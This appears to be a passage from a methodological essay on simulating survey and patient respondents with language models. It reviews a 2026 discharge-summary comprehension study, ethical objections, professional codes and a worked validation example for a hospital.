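Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, studied discharge summaries, which tell patients leaving hospital about their diagnosis, medicines and follow-up care. They had 99 people from an online panel each read three of four anonymised summaries. The readers answered eight questions about the content of each summary, such as whether they could tell what their medicines were called, and two about how clear and difficult it seemed. Four models, all since superseded, answered the same questions while simulating patients who differed in age, ethnicity, gender, education level and how often they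 saw doctors.

The agreement between simulated and real answers varied by education, but not in a simple way. These are the average distances between simulated and real answers to the factual questions, measured in steps between answer options. The last row compares random halves of the human group with each other.

| | Most common answer, no degree | Most common answer, degree | All answers, no degree | All answers, degree |
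|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Real people | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Every model came closer to people with a degree than to people without one when compared on the most common answer, but for Sonnet and Opus the difference was only one step on one of 32 questions. When compared on all the answers, two models came closer to people with a degree and two to people without one.

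The comparison of all answers is also flawed, because a simulation with too little variety can score better than an accurate one. The score is the average distance between a randomly chosen simulated answer and a randomly chosen human one, and lower is better. If a third of people choose each of three options, a simulation that matches those proportions exactly scores 0.89, while one that always picks the middle option scores 0.67. This probably explains why Opus scored lower for people without degrees (0.76) than those people scored against one another (0.82). Ma and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the gaps, so the factual questions add little to the evidence on education. The differences between men and women were smaller and went in both directions.

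Sonnet had a much larger education gap on the questions about how clear the summaries seemed. Its most common answers were 1.63 steps away from those of people without a degree and 0.75 from those of people with one. Its simulated patients with little education found the summaries hard to follow, while the most common answer from the real ones was "very clear" for three of the four. The prompt may partly explain this, because it described these patients only as having a "low education level", but at least 40 of the 48 people in the human group had finished high school. The other three models had gaps of 0.25 steps or less, and one did slightly better for people without a degree.

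The most worrying error for a hospital affected readers in general, not just marginalised or older ones. For three of the summaries, Sonnet's simulated patients nearly always reported that they could identify facts such as their diagnosis. On the same questions, 54% to 87% of real readers answered that the summary didn't provide the information or that they didn't know. Some of the information was missing or only implied, so these readers may have been right. Either way, a hospital that relied on Sonnet would hand out a summary that fails to inform most of its readers. Opus matched the most common human answer to this kind of question 83% of the time, compared with 24% for Sonnet, but a hospital couldn't have known which model to trust without asking real people.

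The largest disagreement in the study probably comes from how Ma and colleagues counted the answers, rather than from a real error. When asked which symptoms should prompt a call to the doctor, Sonnet always chose "all of the above", while the human answers split almost evenly between fever, chest pain and shortness of breath. But people could tick several boxes, and the study counted each tick as a vote. If everyone had ticked those three symptoms, the votes would have split this way.

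We also can't tell from this study whether models simulate older patients worse, though older people are the most likely to receive a discharge summary. Only one of the 99 readers was 65 or over. A third of the simulated patients were 65, but Ma and colleagues didn't analyse them separately because they had so few older people to compare them with.

Hospitals don't run a study every time they revise a leaflet. The alternative to simulation is often a guess by the staff who wrote the leaflet, and a model might well guess better. If models became accurate enough, the objection to simulating patients would disappear. For now, though, a table of results from 2,000 simulated patients looks like evidence, whereas the staff at least know that they are guessing.

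### Harm when nobody acts on the answers

Wang and colleagues argue that portraying a group wrongly is harmful in itself because it continues a long practice of speaking for people who could speak for themselves. Relatives and carers, for example, have often spoken for autistic people and asked for medical treatment when autistic people wanted less stigma and better accommodations. Researchers have also used blindfolded sighted people to stand in for blind people, who deal with the world differently. People who repeatedly see their group portrayed wrongly may start to see themselves that way.

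In *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) asked 19 qualitative researchers, who study people mostly through long interviews, to interview GPT-4 in the role of participants from their own projects. One researcher, called Cameron in the paper, had it play a low-income Latina student from Texas who had just got into an Ivy League university, and also an Ivy League student with no other description. The second student had plenty of resources and a supportive family, and worried mostly about deadlines. The Latina student's answers dwelt on what her community lacked and left out its strengths. Cameron based no decision on these answers, but they would have given someone who knew nothing about the community a lower opinion of it.

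The harm depends a lot on who sees the answers. The Straits Times' *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling* (2026) reports that the news site Axios ran a story on maternal health citing findings that most people trust their doctors and nurses. Axios only made clear afterwards that the findings came from a simulation by the start-up Aaru. A mother who distrusted her doctor would have read that she was in the minority, although nobody had asked any real people. Jennifer Stromer-Galley of Syracuse University, whom Karpas interviewed, worries that if politicians get their idea of the public from simulations and repeat it to voters, the simulations will start to shape what everyone takes to be public opinion.

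But people also misrepresent groups without using language models, and even the average from a good survey hides a lot of disagreement. Better models would reduce the problem too. And if a programmer uses simulated answers to find a broken question and then deletes them, nobody reads them as a portrayal of a group. So this objection is strongest against answers that researchers quote or publish, particularly free text, and very weak against answers used only for testing.

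### A claim to speak for oneself

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, reviewed 13 papers and three commercial products that involved replacing human participants with AI. Speed was a motive in 14 of the 16, lower cost and more diverse data in eight each, and protecting participants from harm in six. Agnew and colleagues list practical obstacles, such as models making false statements and representing minority opinions poorly, but concede that better technology may overcome them. Their main argument is that replacing people defeats the purpose of having them take part.

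Sherry Arnstein argued in 1969 that participation in public planning has to give some power to people who lack it. A real participant can refuse to answer, withdraw, complain, or report an unethical study to a regulator or a journalist. A simulated participant can do none of this, so the researcher or developer ends up with the power the participant would have had.

Simulating people's answers, however accurately, is not the same as consulting them. Suppose a city learns from a perfect simulation that 70% of its older residents oppose closing a day centre. Those residents have had no chance to object that the city is asking the wrong question, or to offer to accept the closure in return for a bus service. They also can't hold the city to answers they never gave.

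The researchers Kapania and colleagues interviewed had a similar worry about consent, because the people a simulated participant is supposed to represent never agreed to take part. They also disliked how much control the method gave them. Sophia, who studies gig workers, pointed out that a researcher who dictates exactly whom to talk to already has expectations about the answers and won't learn much. Esme recalled an artist who volunteered that taking drugs gets his creative process going, and she doubted she could get that from a model.

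Several of the researchers were nevertheless surprised at how closely GPT-4's answers matched their own interviews. Henri, who studies older people's use of assistive technology, recognised the complaint that residents of care homes have little say over their routines. But he could tell that the complaint was real, and not just plausible, only because he had already interviewed older people.

All 19 participants in this study were trained in interviewing, and most were academics, so they had a professional interest in the answer. Kapania and colleagues didn't ask older people or gig workers whether they would mind a simulation standing in for them, and some might prefer that to another long interview.

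A more basic problem with the argument is that ordinary surveys also give people very little power. Someone who ticks "only some" when asked how much confidence they have in banks doesn't get to set the agenda, and a company has no duty to consult pensioners about a toothpaste flavour. People's claim to speak for themselves matters most when a government, hospital or charity is deciding something on their group's behalf.

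Agnew and colleagues accept that people may want to give up their role, but say researchers should ask them and let them keep checking whether the substitute represents them. A digital twin is modelled on a particular person whom researchers can ask, but a persona such as "a 72-year-old widow" is not.

Agnew and colleagues also make an argument that is more about knowledge than power. Researchers understand an answer partly by imagining themselves in the respondent's place. If an alien pressed "2" on a seven-point scale, we would not know whether it preferred the first of two website designs. It is also hard to imagine being in a language model's place, even though it is trained on human text. This argument seems right for interviews about how people make sense of their lives. It matters much less for a forecast, such as the share of patients who will miss an appointment, because a researcher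 can check the forecast by counting.

### What human surveys miss and what they cost

The defence of simulation starts from the fact that human surveys also fail these groups. The Market Research Society's *AI and Synthetic Data in Market Research* (2025) lists among the industry's main problems that researchers misunderstand small but important groups or don't examine them at all, and suggests that synthetic data may help. (Its example of people who are hard to survey is company executives.)

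Cheap human surveys can be particularly inaccurate for small groups. Pew Research Center warns that online polls that anyone can join attract people who rush through for the reward and tend to answer yes. Suppose 1% of adults belong to a certain church, and 2% of respondents say yes to everything. About 3% will then appear to belong, two thirds of them falsely. If a simulation disagrees with such a poll about the church's members, the error may well be in the poll.

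Good surveys are expensive. Tewari (2026) reports in *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* that one company charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. But people who already belong to an online panel are cheap to survey. Ma and colleagues paid their 99 readers $4 each, or about $400 in total, so cost is hardly a reason to simulate them.

Surveys become expensive when they have to reach people who aren't on a panel. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report by a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) suspect that the more expensive a population is to reach, the less accurately models simulate it. If they are right, simulation saves the most money on the populations for which it is least accurate.

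Taking part in research can also be a burden. One of Henri's participants, who had lost her son and her husband, cried during the interview. Agnew and colleagues accept that the practical obstacles they describe don't undermine the case for using simulation to protect people from harm, as in experiments on what to say to somebody who is suicidal. Wang and colleagues would allow simulation when the material is distressing, when a study would otherwise cost too much, or when it supplements human participants, as in a pilot.

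Using simulated answers makes sense as a way to ask less of people. Researchers could try 20 versions of a question about bereavement on a model and ask real widows only the gentlest. But if the purpose is to find out how widows react, using a model instead of asking them means inventing the answer.

Critics and defenders of simulated respondents agree most readily on using them to pilot surveys. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) supports using models to complement participants but not to replace them. Wihbey and D’Alonzo, in *AI simulations of audience attitudes and policy preferences*, find models useful for refining surveys but generally unreliable as substitutes for people, especially in policy. Rothschild and colleagues suggest testing a questionnaire on simulated respondents to find ambiguous wording or rules that send people to the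 wrong question.

Ma and colleagues' results suggest that even piloting a questionnaire with simulated answers has limits. Sonnet found information in the summaries that most readers missed, so it would probably also understand questions that many people can't follow. Simulated pilots should be better at finding faults in a questionnaire's logic than at finding questions that would confuse a tired 85-year-old.

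### Why scarce data is a poor reason to simulate

A shortage of human data makes it tempting to simulate people's answers but hard to check the simulation, as with the rare groups that Argyle and colleagues hoped to simulate.

Suppose a researcher wants to show that a simulation is within d of the truth on a yes-or-no question. Assume that the simulation is in fact perfect and that the group is evenly divided. To have an 80% chance of showing this at the usual 5% significance level, she needs about this many members of the group:

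$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\times 0.25}{d^2}\approx\frac{2.14}{d^2}$$

For a limit of 10 points (d = 0.10), she needs to interview 214 people. Those interviews alone have a margin of error of only 6.7 points, because the margin is $0.98/\sqrt{n}$, which always comes to about two thirds of d. By the time she can vouch for the simulation to within 10 points, she already has a more precise answer from the interviews. With 20 people, she could only rule out simulation errors larger than 33 points, while a survey of those 20 would have a margin of error of 22 points.

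Checking a simulation is only worthwhile if the result carries over to questions that a researcher hasn't put to real people. Rothschild and colleagues warn against assuming that good performance in one use will carry over to another, or that it will last. A researcher can test this by checking whether accuracy on some old questions predicts accuracy on others, but not for a group that surveys have hardly covered.

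Rothschild and colleagues see a related danger in using a model to fill in answers for groups that are sparse or missing in a survey. Ordinary statistical methods also fill such gaps by borrowing from other data, but their assumptions are explicit, while a prompted model's are hidden. In the same report, they suggest that better models may help researchers add simulated answers from hard-to-reach groups to human samples. This is hard to reconcile with their suspicion that models simulate these groups worst.

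Sometimes researchers can't interview anybody and a decision can't wait. A model's guess may then be better than nothing, as long as everyone calls it a guess. Direct estimation suits this better than personas, because it is openly a forecast. It also helps to ask whether a 20-point error would change the decision, because the guess isn't good enough if it would and isn't really needed if it wouldn't.

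### What the professional codes require

AAPOR's members amended their ethics code, *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), in June 2026. Under the code, only humans count as respondents, and researchers shouldn't call AI-generated data a "poll" or a "survey". Researchers who include simulated cases in a study have to identify them, explain how they generated them and state how many human responses they collected. They must also describe how people checked the AI's output, or disclose that they don't know.

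The code for market researchers is less strict about vocabulary. Over 60 associations in more than 50 countries recognise ICC/ESOMAR (2025), the joint code of the International Chamber of Commerce and the research association ESOMAR. It permits synthetic data and synthetic personas, but researchers must tell the client about them and state how much human oversight there was. They must also disclose any significant use in published findings, reflect the target group as accurately as possible, and be open about gaps in how the data represent the population.

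The ICC/ESOMAR code also requires researchers to respect a person's request not to reuse their data for other purposes. This seems to protect someone who doesn't want their old survey answers turned into a digital twin, but the code has no similar protection for a group whose members object to a persona representing them.

Neither code sets a maximum error or requires a separate accuracy check for each group, so their disclosure rules protect a study's readers much better than the people it misrepresents. AAPOR's code requires researchers to publish the total number of human responses, but they only have to release subgroup sample sizes on request, within 30 days. A reader could see that a study had 1,000 human respondents without learning that four were over 80.

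Pew goes further than either code by interviewing only real people for its reports. Courtney Kennedy, who is in charge of its methods, gives scientific reasons for this, but adds that the point of polling will still be to ask real people even if AI comes to imitate their answers more accurately.

### How to check a simulation before using it

Suppose a hospital wants to use simulated patients to test new drafts of a discharge leaflet, and many of its patients are 75 or over. (All the figures in this example are made up.)

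The hospital should start by writing down what the simulated answers will decide. Claudio Novelli, the Yale researcher whom Karpas interviewed, recommends asking whether the purpose is to understand people or to choose an action, how risky and reversible the choice is, and how closely the simulation resembles real people. Unlike discarding a confusing draft, closing the telephone helpline because simulated patients don't seem to need it is not easy to reverse, so the hospital should rule out that use from the start. It should also ask some of its older patients what they need from a leaflet, because otherwise the staff alone decide what the test measures.

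Next, the hospital needs a benchmark of real answers from older patients, because neither younger patients nor the few older people on an online panel can stand in for them. The hospital surveys 200 patients aged 75 and over and 200 younger ones, at the bedside, by telephone or by post. It fixes the model, prompt and settings before anyone looks at the human answers, since a researcher who can keep rewriting the prompt will eventually get a match. If the hospital wants to adjust the prompt, it should use a separate set of patients.

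Patients say whether they can find out when to take each medicine, and rate the leaflet's clarity from 1 to 5. The results might look like this, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Real | Simulated | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can find the times, 75 and over | 60% | 78% | +18 points (11 to 25) |
| Can find the times, under 75 | 75% | 78% | +3 points (−3 to 9) |
| Gap, older minus younger | −15 points | 0 points | +15 points (6 to 24) |
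| Standard deviation of clarity ratings, 75 and over | 1.2 | 0.6 | Half the real spread |

The hospital needs all four rows because the error for younger patients looks fine, and only the other rows show that the model gives both age groups the same answer and that the simulated older patients agree with one another far too much. The standard deviation also needs an interval, which the hospital can get by resampling its real patients.

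The intervals have to reflect the uncertainty in the human answers, or noise in the benchmark could be mistaken for a model error. 50+1, a website that averages polls, doesn't collect simulated ones, and explains that a real poll's uncertainty can be measured because the poll has a finite number of actual respondents. Simulating 10,000 older patients instead of 200 would make the 78% look very precise, but the figure would still be 18 points too high.

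The hospital then compares the simulation with simple baselines. If a third of its patients are 75 or over, 70% of all patients can find the times. Assuming that older patients match this overall figure would give an error of 10 points, which is already smaller than the simulation's. But the hospital only knows the 70% because it ran a survey, so a handful of interviews is a fairer comparison. An estimate from 20 older patients would typically be wrong by about 9 points, half the simulation's error, and would take perhaps a day or two to collect. Their answers could also be used to correct the simulation, but that adds little if the model can't distinguish between older patients.

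Before collecting any of this data, the hospital should set the error at which it will abandon simulation, based on the decision at stake. If an error of 10 points could lead staff to approve a bad leaflet, the hospital might abandon simulation for any group unless the whole interval for the error lies within 10 points of zero. This rule rightly counts a wide interval against the simulation. With only 50 older patients, the interval would extend about 14 points each way, so even a perfect simulation would fail.

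By this rule, the hospital can keep using simulated patients under 75 to screen early drafts. It should repeat the check when the developer changes the model or when the leaflet covers a new subject, and real patients should still read the final version. The simulation failed for patients aged 75 and over, so the hospital has to ask them about every draft.
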